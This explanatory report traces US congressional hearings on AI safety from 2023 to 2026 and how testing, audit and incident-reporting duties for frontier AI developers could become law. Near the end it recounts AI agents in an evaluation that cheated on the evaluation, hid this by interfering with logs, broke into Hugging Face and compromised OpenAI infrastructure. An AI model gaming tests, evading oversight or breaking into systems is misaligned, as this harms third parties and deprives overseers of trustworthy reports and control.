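# Congressional hearings on AI safety and how testing and reporting duties for high-risk AI models become law

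## What federal law requires of AI developers today

As of 4 December 2026, no federal statute requires a company to test a frontier model before releasing it, to let anyone else test it, or to tell the government when it goes wrong. Companies do some of these things under voluntary arrangements with the executive branch. Since 2023, congressional committees have held hearings on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, and members of both parties have introduced bills that would require developers to test their models and report what they find, but Congress has enacted none of them.

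A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Lawmakers need a more precise definition, so they usually set a threshold for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. One House bill of September 2026, which would pause advanced AI development, sets the threshold at 10^25 operations and would have a new cabinet secretary adjust it every year, according to The Standard. The duties at issue fall on the developer, the company that trains the model. A deployer is a company that uses the model in a product or service. If a hospital buys access to an OpenAI model to sort patients' messages, OpenAI is the developer and the hospital is the deployer.

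Developers test their models because nobody can tell from a model's design what it will be able to do. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, and a resulting skill, such as finding flaws in software, shows only when someone tries the model out. Legislators worry most about abilities that could lead to catastrophic risk, which bills often define as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Help with biological or chemical weapons could cause harm on that scale, and so could a cyberattack. Another concern is the conduct of agents, which are models that carry out long tasks without a person prompting each step. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that agents hacked into other companies' systems, according to a Reuters report in Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

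### Testing, auditing and reporting

A test measures what a model can do or how it behaves. A benchmark is a test with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that lets anyone compare models. In October 2026, the company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark that should help government agencies judge how risky a model is in chemistry (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Scale's partner was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. Since the autumn, its official name has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence".

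Pre-deployment evaluation is testing a model before customers or the public can use it. Agents are harder to evaluate. Sayash Kapoor, who studies agent evaluation, explained in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that older methods check only the end result, such as whether the agent booked the right flight, and can miss a huge mistake it made on the way.

An audit checks whether a developer has the safeguards it claims to have and whether they work. A developer whose model tests well could still fail an audit because, for instance, too many employees can copy the model's weights. Six companies that signed a White House accord in September have agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. The Associated Press pointed out that, for now, large developers can limit outside evaluators' access and do without their evaluations.

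On 16 October 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) joined CAISI's parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the civilian cyber defense agency CISA (the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) in publishing ten voluntary practices for organizations that train and evaluate AI agents. One practice is to share information about "control incidents" and near-misses with CAISI and the NSA, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. A control incident is a significant action, such as an unauthorized payment, that nobody instructed the agent to take and that breaches the operator's limits on its task or on human oversight. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that if an agent obeys malicious instructions from an outsider, the agencies treat its actions as instructed, so those actions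 fall outside the core of the definition.

Wording of this kind will matter much more in a statute. Legislation usually uses the term "critical safety incident" for an event that developers must report, such as the theft of model weights or loss of control of a model. A narrow definition would leave the government uninformed about the incidents it omits.

Congress could require testing, audits or reporting without requiring the other two. If it required only reporting, a developer could publish an alarming test result and still release the model the next day.

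### The legal position in December 2026

No federal statute imposes testing or reporting duties specifically on developers of frontier models. The executive branch relies instead on CAISI's agreements, an executive order of June 2026 and the September accord. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to report to the government, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. AI companies are still subject to general federal law. Breaking into a computer is a crime whether or not the intruder uses a model, and a company that suffers a security breach may have to report it to CISA. Some states have also passed their own laws.

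### CAISI's testing agreements

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). It had partnered with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, and had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the Trump administration's directives. The agreements let government evaluators examine models before and after release, and provide for joint research. Developers frequently hand over versions with safeguards reduced or removed, because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to fulfil it, and evaluators want to measure that ability. Some of the work can take place in classified settings, with experts from other agencies. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

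NIST mentioned no penalty for a developer that withholds a model or withdraws, and no federal statute requires a developer to hold back a model that CAISI finds dangerous. CAISI tells developers about weaknesses, which they can then fix, and informs the government about upcoming models.

It is doubtful whether CAISI can do this well with its current resources. The Associated Press reported in November that it receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent leader. The administration hired and fired one director within days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. CAISI has also stopped publishing its research, so outsiders cannot tell what it found in a model or whether the developer did anything about it. In August, members of Congress began asking why it had stopped. Two former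 officials, speaking anonymously, said CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this arrangement could lead to altered or muted findings in deference to the industry, while others expect it to bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Much of it concerns the government's own computers. The order gave agencies 30 days to prioritize cyber defense. It gave the Treasury the same deadline to form a voluntary clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure coordinate how they find software vulnerabilities and distribute patches. These instructions bind federal agencies and impose no duties on AI developers.

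Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) deals with frontier models. Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring AI models' ability in cyber operations. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Because the threshold depends only on cyber capability, a model could be trained with enormous compute and still not meet it. The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can use the framework to ask the government whether a model in development meets the threshold, give the government access to a covered model, and work with officials to choose which "trusted partners" receive it early.

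The access lasts up to 30 days, so a developer that allowed only a week would be within the order's terms. It ends when the developer plans to release the model to those other trusted partners, which may be well before the public sees it. An earlier draft specified 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. An agency therefore cannot cite section 3 as its authority for such a requirement. Commentary often describes the order as ruling out mandatory licensing altogether, but Congress can still create it by statute, and no executive order could take that power away.

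A developer that stays out of the framework breaks no rule, and the order contains no penalty for one that joins and then withholds a model. Developers are supposed to get safeguards for confidentiality and intellectual property, but under section 5(c) the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. The details would have to come from the framework, which the administration had not released when a group of advocates wrote to Trump on 9 September asking him to make it public (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

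### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 is a single page titled "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A later Associated Press story names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, instead, but reports from the time agree that it was Brockman. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the White House meeting but did not sign, the Hindustan Times noted. Microsoft does have a testing agreement with CAISI.

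IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the accord at length. Each company commits to internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical threats and preventing models from hacking into systems. An internal team and an independent external auditor or evaluator each check that the controls work. A committee of independent board members receives their reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems they find. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The commitments do not include giving the government a model to test or publishing an auditor's findings.

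For two months the accord had no public timetable. The White House announced one on 3 December after meeting with the signatories, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to have its internal team and external auditor and announce how it will implement the internal controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim to" have a board committee meet by that date to review compliance, which is a weaker commitment than the others.

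The law provides no consequence for a company that misses these dates. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and in November the Associated Press observed that his administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. On 4 October, Trump had announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It is the obvious candidate to monitor them, but nothing released at the time gave it a role in enforcement, as El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* reported. Its main assignment is to report within 120 days, or by around the start of February 2027, on the risks and opportunities of AI and the government's role. Its work includes examining how companies now report AI incidents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026).

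A company that falsely told its customers it had kept the commitments might face action from the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices generally. The case would mainly concern the false claim rather than the model's safety. The new dates make a lapse easier to notice if somebody publishes whether the companies met them.

The accord's signatories, including Trump, agreed that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

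### Congress, the president and the public

Congress must pass a bill to write anything into law. A member introduces the bill in the House or the Senate, sometimes after circulating a discussion draft for comment. The chamber then refers it to the committee or committees that cover its subject. The committee may hold a hearing to question witnesses, and then a markup to amend the text and vote on sending it to the full chamber. Both chambers must pass the same text in floor votes before it goes to the president for signature or veto. Many bills get no further than referral to a committee. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, S. 5493, on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced its House counterpart, H.R. 10538, the next day. The Senate bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation and the House bill to the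 Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, and neither has become law. Any bill still pending when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 expires, and its sponsors must introduce it again.

Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, after two years in which Republicans led both and mostly favored innovation over safeguards. In the November midterms, Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and a 56–44 majority in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Hakeem Jeffries is set to become Speaker of the House, and Senate Democrats have re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader. Democrats will still lack the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate and the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto.

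Democrats' leading ideas include federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models and mandatory incident reporting, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), but they have not agreed on which of these belong in a final bill or on whether federal rules should displace state ones. Some Republicans may help, and one, Nathaniel Moran of Texas, is among the three chairs of a new House caucus on AI safety. But cooperation on the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) has limits. Its Democratic author, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it and may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who has not signed on to the changes, Lau and colleagues report.

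Trump is the larger obstacle. According to El Cronista, he has encouraged "self-policing", resists anything he thinks could slow American companies in their competition with China, and has ruled out federal AI regulation. He did ask Congress for AI legislation in March. The Associated Press's list of his requests includes protecting children, holding down electricity costs, respecting intellectual property, preventing censorship and educating Americans about AI, but not testing frontier models.

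Public opinion leans the other way, at least in general terms. In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 64% of American adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About three-quarters of Democrats chose "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans. Roughly 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. These answers concern pace and priorities, and someone who gives them may still dislike a particular testing law. Neither party has much of an advantage on the issue. About 4 in 10 Americans trust neither party on AI, and only about half of each party's supporters think their own party is better equipped than the other.

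## What a congressional hearing can and cannot do

A hearing cannot require anyone to test a model or report an incident, and a committee can hold many hearings on a subject without approving a bill. Hearings give members information, a public record and attention, and how much of each depends heavily on the chair. All the chairs will be Democrats from January.

### From the chair's decision to the printed record

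The committee chair decides whether to hold a hearing and what it will cover. *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026), by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, explains that the rules seldom require a committee to hold a hearing before acting on a bill. A committee can also hold a hearing without a bill, and it does not have to draft one afterwards.

Each chamber has its own rules for hearings. In the House, the committee chair must normally announce a hearing's date, place and subject at least a week ahead. *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (Hudiburg, 2025) lists the exceptions: the committee can vote to shorten the notice, or the chair can shorten it for good cause with the agreement of the ranking member, who leads the minority party on the committee.

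The majority also controls most of the witness list. The two parties' staffs usually negotiate over it, and a guide by the House Rules Committee Democrats (2011) describes some committees that gave the minority a third of the places and others that gave it one witness per panel. If the majority refuses the minority's requests, a majority of the minority's members can demand at least one day of hearings with witnesses they choose. They rarely do, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025), though Democrats on the Judiciary Committee used the rule in 2005 during the reauthorization of the USA PATRIOT Act. The chair still picks the date, and the majority-controlled committee decides whether testimony is relevant. Republicans will be the minority relying on this rule in 2027.

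Witnesses submit written testimony before they appear. The Energy and Commerce Committee, for example, asks for it two working days ahead. Witnesses from outside government attach a curriculum vitae and disclose any federal grants or contracts, and any payments from foreign governments, from the past 36 months that relate to the subject. The committee should post the testimony online a day before the hearing if it can, and must post it no later than a day after. At the hearing, witnesses give only a short summary.

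Under House rules, each member then gets five minutes to question each witness. That is not much time for a technical subject, especially if the member spends part of it on a speech. A committee can allow longer questioning, including by its staff. After the hearing, staff may draft further written questions for the witnesses, as the Congressional Research Service's *Hearings in the House of Representatives* notes. If a developer could not say at the hearing which dangerous capabilities it had tested for, the committee can ask for a written answer, where vagueness is harder to excuse. The committee usually prints the transcript with any supplementary material it has approved, although no rule requires it to.

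### Subpoenas, oaths and closed doors

Committees hold legislative hearings to gather information about a bill or possible bill. They hold oversight hearings to examine how the executive branch runs a program or agency, such as CAISI. Investigative hearings usually concern alleged wrongdoing by officials or by private companies whose conduct may call for a new law. The Senate also holds confirmation hearings on the president's nominees.

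A committee has the same power to compel testimony whatever type of hearing it holds, so these labels matter less than they seem to. If a chief executive declines an invitation, the committee can let the matter drop or issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents. Committees use subpoenas and oaths most often in investigations because those witnesses are the least willing. In the House, the majority can issue subpoenas without consulting the minority, according to Gibson Dunn's *Congressional Investigations in the 119th Congress* (2025). The House adopts its rules every two years, so the new majority could change this in January, though it would have little reason to.

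A frontier developer may find a demand for documents more uncomfortable than a televised hearing. A committee could ask for internal test results or incident logs. But a subpoena can only make the company disclose what it already knows or has written down. It cannot make the company run new tests or delay a model's release.

If a witness defies a subpoena, Congress has three ways to respond. It can refer the witness to the Justice Department to be prosecuted for contempt, a misdemeanor that carries up to a year in jail and a fine, according to PolicyRisk's *Congressional Investigations & Contempt of Congress* (2026). It can ask a federal court to order the witness to comply. Or it can detain the witness on its own authority, a power it has not used for generations. Prosecution depends on a department that answers to the president, and a civil case can take so long that the information no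 longer matters. Both problems are worst when the witness is a government official. An AI company is easier to compel than a cabinet secretary because it cannot claim executive privilege.

Lying to a committee is a separate offense. The Congressional Research Service (2007) names three statutes that prosecutors can use against perjury, false statements and obstruction of committee proceedings. Each carries up to five years in prison. Only perjury requires an oath, so an executive who lies without being sworn in can still be prosecuted under the other two. Prosecutors have to show that the witness knew the statement was false. An executive who tells a committee that the company will test every model before release, and means it, commits no crime if the company later decides not to.

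Much of the questioning in an investigation happens out of public view. House rules let committee lawyers take compulsory depositions, but many witnesses agree to a voluntary "transcribed interview" instead, as Covington's *Congressional Investigations and the Rules of the 119th Congress* (2025) explains. A dispute over this format arose in November 2026, when House committees arranged to interview Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, amid questions about export controls on its chips. Gregory Meeks, the ranking Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said the interview "should not replace a public hearing" and asked the chairman to hold one. Senator Andy Kim wanted Huang and two cabinet secretaries to testify under oath before the Senate Banking Committee. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects these statements and dozens of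 other demands from Democrats, who could only make requests while in the minority but will be able to issue subpoenas in January.

A committee can also close a hearing. In the House, most committees must first vote to do so in open session, with a majority of members present, and find that the testimony would endanger national security, compromise sensitive law enforcement information or violate a law or House rule. Testimony about a model's ability to help someone build a biological weapon could plausibly meet the national security test, but protecting a company from embarrassment would not. Closed briefings are less formal. Officials or company staff tell members what they know, often about classified matters, and the public usually gets no transcript. Members may learn more in a briefing than in a hearing, but they cannot quote classified material when they argue for a bill.

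### How testimony can affect a bill

A hearing can change a bill most directly by giving its sponsor new facts. A sponsor who learns from a witness that a company found a dangerous capability only after releasing a model has a reason to write a testing duty that continues after release. Witnesses also point out drafting mistakes, such as a definition that would accidentally cover university laboratories. Gathering this kind of information is the textbook purpose of a hearing, and it is most useful while the sponsor is still willing to change the text.

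A company may also commit itself in public. If its chief executive endorses outside testing, its lobbyists will find it awkward to oppose a bill requiring it, and members can quote the testimony to them. But the commitment has no legal force, and an executive can endorse "testing" without agreeing to any particular test, deadline or penalty.

A hearing's printed record can still matter after a bill becomes law. Agencies that write regulations under the law, and courts that interpret it, may consult the record to see what Congress heard about the problem. Some judges refuse to look beyond the words of a statute, and those who look further generally give one witness's opinion less weight than a committee's own report on the bill. A sponsor who wants "critical safety incident" to include near-misses should therefore write them into the definition rather than rely on hearing testimony.

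Other members and lobbyists also learn from a hearing that the chair considers a subject worth the committee's time. A hearing can win support for a bill. Members who do not follow AI closely may care whether a union or a trade association from their state backs it, and they can find out at the hearing before they have to vote.

### What political scientists have found

*How Are Politicians Informed?* (Ban, Park and You) covers 74,082 congressional hearings from 1960 to 2018 and sorts their 755,540 witnesses by type of organization. Executive-branch officials were the largest group, at about a quarter. Corporations and research bodies (think tanks and universities) each supplied between 8% and 9%. The number of witnesses has fallen to about a fifth of its peak in the late 1970s.

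One study measured the kind of information witnesses brought to House hearings by counting words associated with analysis, such as those common in requests for information, in the transcripts. Officials and researchers used these words at the highest rate, and private citizens and religious representatives at the lowest. The gap between officials and citizens was real but modest, about 32 words in an average testimony of 1,923, and a word count is a rough measure of whether anyone learned anything.

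Ban and colleagues mainly compared House hearings on a specific bill with hearings held without one, using regressions that compared hearings within the same committee, policy area and Congress. Committees heard relatively more from officials, researchers and corporations when there was no bill. Hearings on a bill had more witnesses from a wider range of groups, with a larger share from unions, trade associations and membership organizations. Ban and colleagues conclude that committees use hearings without a bill to learn about an issue, and hearings on a bill to gauge its political prospects and build a case for it. If so, experts on AI evaluation have more to gain from testifying early, before the chair has settled on a text.

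Divided government, meaning a House majority and a president from different parties, also changed the mix of witnesses. The share from the executive branch fell by 2.6 percentage points, while researchers' share rose by about two points. The fall was concentrated on issues the president had emphasized in State of the Union addresses. In 2027 a Democratic House will face a Republican president who talks about AI constantly, so this pattern suggests that somewhat fewer officials would testify at AI hearings. That could be a real loss, since CAISI no longer publishes its findings. However, the data record only who testified, so they don't show whether an official was absent because the chair did not invite one or because the agency did not send one.

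In 1995 Congress abolished its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised committees on new technology. The same researchers compared the two House committees that had relied on it most, the Science Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee, with other committees before and after the change. The two committees' share of witnesses from research bodies dropped by at least 24% rather than rising to make up for the loss, perhaps because committees lost staff at the same time and had nobody to find the right experts. This comparison is the closest the paper comes to an experiment, but with only two committees in the affected group, anything else peculiar to them in 1995 could explain part of the drop.

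In *When Do Politicians Grandstand?*, Park scored more than a million statements by members in 12,820 House hearings between 1997 and 2016 for grandstanding. She defined this as praising or denouncing someone, taking a position on a policy, or asking a question meant to embarrass a witness. Trained online workers compared pairs of passages and picked the one with more grandstanding. Park then trained statistical models on their choices and used the models to score everything else. On passages not used to train the models, the models' scores correlated with the workers' at 0.70, which is good enough for averages but unreliable for any single remark.

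The same member grandstanded more in the minority than in the majority. The difference was about 0.6 points on a 100-point scale under divided government and 1.3 under unified government, compared with a standard deviation of 4.3. Chairs grandstanded much less than other members. Park thinks this is because members who cannot pass bills make speeches instead. Lewallen, Park and Theriault (2024) add in *Grandstanding in Congressional hearings is not just about winning elections* that members grandstand more in hearings about problems than in hearings about solutions. A hearing on whether AI is dangerous will therefore probably produce more speeches than one on how an auditor should get access to a model.

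Voters seem to reward grandstanding. Park (2023) tested this with the same scores in *Electoral rewards for political grandstanding*, and Roll Call's *Why is Congress grandstanding* (2021) reported her finding that a member's vote share tends to rise when the member grandstands more than in the previous Congress. Comparing members with themselves rules out fixed traits such as personality, but not things that change, such as a popular cause that brings a member both speeches and votes.

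An experiment avoids that problem by changing one condition at a time. In *A Lab Experiment on Committee Hearings*, Park varied how far participants' preferences diverged and how much they could gain from posturing. Participants postured more when either increased. But they were playing a laboratory game, without donors or voters.

None of these studies measured whether a hearing changed a law. That would be very hard to measure because committee chairs choose which bills get hearings, and they tend to choose bills they already want to pass. Even if bills with hearings became law twice as often as bills without them, the chair's support might account for the whole difference. To separate the two effects, a researcher would need committees to choose bills for hearings at random, which no chair would agree to do.

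### The permitting hearings

The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's work on permitting, the federal approvals that pipelines, power lines and factories need, shows how an extensive hearing record can lead to a bill. During the Congress that began in 2025, the committee held 18 hearings on permitting and heard 81 witnesses. Its chairman, Brett Guthrie, said in the committee's *Chairman Guthrie Delivers Opening Statement at Rules Committee Hearing on Permitting Reform* that this work resulted in the POWER Act, a package of changes to the Federal Power Act, the Clean Air Act and other laws.

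On 1 December 2026, the House took up the Senate's amendment to H.R. 2347, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. Guthrie supported it as a compromise. It contained some measures he liked, on pipelines, environmental reviews and lawsuits, but not all of his committee's priorities. He also objected to provisions on electricity transmission that he thought gave the federal government too much power, including rules on who pays for new lines and on taking private land for them.

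Guthrie said he had worked to soften those provisions, and the hearings may have helped by giving him evidence to bargain with. His statements don't establish whether they did, since he had every reason to credit his own committee's work and did not identify a provision that any of the 81 witnesses had changed. The House committee's 18 hearings did not give it control of the final text. A House committee that spends 2027 building a record on AI testing could likewise end up voting on a Senate bill with different thresholds or weaker penalties.

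The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Chairman Guthrie Delivers Floor Remarks on Bipartisan Permitting Reform* (2026) shows that Guthrie was adding to the record as late as the day of the debate, when he submitted an exchange between Senators Lankford and Lee and said he agreed with its substance. The exchange was about state right-of-first-refusal laws, which let existing utilities build new transmission lines before competitors can. Members put such exchanges on the record in the hope that agencies and courts will read the law their way.

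## AI safety hearings from 2023 to 2026 and the bills they fed

Witnesses at the first Senate hearings on advanced AI, in 2023, asked for most of the duties that bills propose today, including tests before release, independent audits and a regulator that could stop a dangerous model. It is often hard to tell whether the bills took these ideas from the hearings. Sometimes a sponsor credits a witness, or the bill repeats something specific from the testimony. Otherwise the only evidence is that the bill came after the hearing, which is weak when many people were proposing the same things.

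### The licensing proposal of 2023

On 16 May 2023, the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law questioned Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry. Its chair, Democrat Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a statement in a synthetic copy of his voice. The mood was largely friendly. Techyes reported that Altman supported many of the senators' proposed reforms and took up the idea of a new agency to license AI development by larger companies.

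When Senator John Kennedy asked what rules the witnesses would write, Altman described an agency that would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and could take the license away. Safety standards would include tests for abilities such as a model copying itself onto outside computers, and independent experts would check compliance. Marcus wanted a safety review before wide release, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of drugs, and a regulator that could recall a model afterwards. Montgomery disagreed with both men, saying IBM preferred rules for particular uses of AI, strictest for the riskiest uses, to a new agency for the technology itself. Her approach suits a hiring tool, whose harm depends on how an employer uses it, but works less well for a model that can find security flaws, because the model has that ability before anyone chooses a use for it.

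Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell testified to the same subcommittee on 25 July. Amodei warned that within two or three years models might help people without expertise carry out biological attacks. He asked for a testing and auditing regime for new models and more money for NIST, because nobody yet knew how to measure many of the risks. Bengio wanted limits on access to the most powerful systems and publicly funded research into defenses. Russell asked for a regulator that could take rule-breaking systems off the market and a kill switch for any system that broke into other computers or copied itself.

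In September 2023, Blumenthal and the subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published a framework for a law. Developers of advanced general-purpose models would have to register with an independent oversight body and hold a license from it, which would require them to test models before release and report harmful incidents. The framework would also let people sue over harm from AI. According to Techyes' *Sen. Blumenthal hopes to pass AI legislation by year’s end*, Blumenthal told a hearing that month that he hoped to pass licensing rules by the end of the year, and he planned further hearings to help his colleagues understand the technology.

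This is the strongest evidence that any of the early hearings had influence. The two senators who wrote the framework had questioned the witnesses, and the license, tests and oversight body it proposed all match requests made in the testimony. But the senators had brought some of these ideas to the May hearing, so the witnesses probably did more to confirm the plan than to create it. Altman's endorsement still let the sponsors argue that the industry itself wanted a license.

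Congress never voted on the framework. In September 2025, the senators who wrote it introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), which would have the Energy Department test advanced models without creating a separate licensing agency. This shared authorship links the bill more closely to the framework than to a Judiciary hearing on chatbots held that month. Blumenthal asked for pre-deployment testing at the hearing, as Akin's *AI Hearings* (2025) recorded, but he was talking about protecting minors, and he had wanted testing since 2023.

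### Schumer's closed forums

Between September and December 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three colleagues held nine "Insight Forums", where senators heard from executives, researchers, unions and civil rights groups. The sessions were closed to the press and the public. Participants submitted written statements, but there was no transcript, so outsiders cannot check what each participant conceded.

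At the first forum, on 13 September, Schumer asked the guests, who included Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whether the government should have a role in regulating AI, and all of them raised their hands. The senators learned little from this, because supporters of a licensing agency and supporters of a few voluntary standards could both say yes. Hawley stayed away and objected to meeting the largest companies in private. One of the last forums covered extreme risks, including loss of control.

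In May 2024, Schumer and his three colleagues presented a policy roadmap as the product of the forums, so its origin is better documented than that of most bills. They called for $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-defense AI research and left rules on testing and risk to the committees. The roadmap contained no bill text and imposed no duties.

### Former insiders, September 2024

By 2024, some former insiders were asking Congress to regulate the AI companies they had left. On 17 September 2024, Blumenthal's subcommittee heard from Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, and former employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta. Toner, by then at Georgetown University, focused on the gap between what people inside the leading companies say about AI and what the public hears (*Written testimony of Helen Toner*, 2024). She asked for transparency requirements, and she and William Saunders,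 a former OpenAI employee, also wanted legal protection for employees who report dangers.

David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta, said that the companies' chief executives called for regulation in public while their lobbyists tried to kill or weaken each bill, according to the news report *Former OpenAI, Meta, Google officials urge Congress to adopt AI safety*. If he was right, members of Congress should give more weight to a company's position on a specific bill than to its testimony about regulation in general.

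Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, eight months after the hearing. The bill would protect employees who report AI dangers or violations, much as the witnesses had asked, and it was still in committee at the end of that year. But Grassley had already written to OpenAI about its restrictive nondisclosure agreements in August 2024, the month before the hearing, after employees complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission. That complaint is at least as likely a source for his bill as the testimony.

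### Altman on government approval, 2023 and 2025

Altman testified in the Senate again on 8 May 2025, this time before the Commerce Committee, with executives from Microsoft, AMD and CoreWeave. Republicans had taken control of the Senate, and the committee's chair, Ted Cruz, had called the hearing to discuss beating China in AI. The companies mostly asked for power, data centers, chips and light regulation. When Cruz asked how harmful it would be for the United States to adopt a European-style system of prior government approval, Altman said it would be "disastrous".

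Two years earlier, in 2023, Altman had volunteered the idea of a licensing agency that could shut a company out of frontier development. Under that proposal, a company would have needed the government's permission to build a frontier model. His defenders can point out that a license could cover a developer's whole operation, whereas prior approval could mean an official signing off on every release. Cruz's question was also loaded, since the European Union does not require prior approval for general-purpose models. But Altman did not tell Cruz that a well-designed license would be acceptable.

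The bill most closely related to the hearing is Cruz's SANDBOX Act of September 2025, which would let companies apply for waivers from federal rules while they try out AI products. Cruz had announced the plan in his opening statement, before anyone testified. The bill was still in committee at the end of 2025.

OpenAI changed its position again in September 2026, when its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation", including testing standards, independent assessments and incident reporting, according to Reuters' *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). His proposal brought back the tests and outside assessments Altman had asked for in 2023, but not the license. Amodei went further than he had in 2023 in an essay on 30 November 2026. He asked Congress to require risk assessments, put outside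 evaluators inside AI companies and let the government halt development of a model too powerful to contain, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

### The Hugging Face breach

House members had begun examining autonomous attacks before OpenAI changed its position. On 17 December 2025, two Homeland Security subcommittees heard about a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Anthropic's Claude for largely autonomous espionage against about 30 targets (Lee, *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*). On 4 June 2026, the cybersecurity subcommittee questioned Google, the industry's Frontier Model Forum and others about AI's effect on critical infrastructure (Hendrix, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, 2026). These hearings dealt mainly with defending networks and are better read as background than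 as the source of any testing bill.

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code, without outside direction. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the break-in. Chris Painter gave these figures to the Senate, according to Liu's *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026). Painter is president of Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests frontier models and was one of two outside organizations to analyze the breach. He said the agents had found ways to cheat on the evaluation and spent days hiding it, partly by interfering with logs. The break-in grew out of that effort.

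The investigators depended on OpenAI for their access. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told the Senate that there had been several rogue swarms, including at least one that seriously compromised OpenAI's infrastructure. He said in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* that METR could investigate only one incident and had six days on the premises. Two legal experts quoted by Common Dreams said that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to examine such a breach. They wanted a federal body that could compel documents and testimony.

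Members of Congress proposed bills without waiting for hearings. On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let federal authorities shut down rogue models. The announcement on Lieu's website, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), ties the bill directly to the breach. Russell had asked three years earlier for a kill switch for use in almost these circumstances, but this doesn't show that Lieu or Moran took the idea from him. On the same day, six House members proposed independent security audits for the most powerful models, Reuters reported in *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026).

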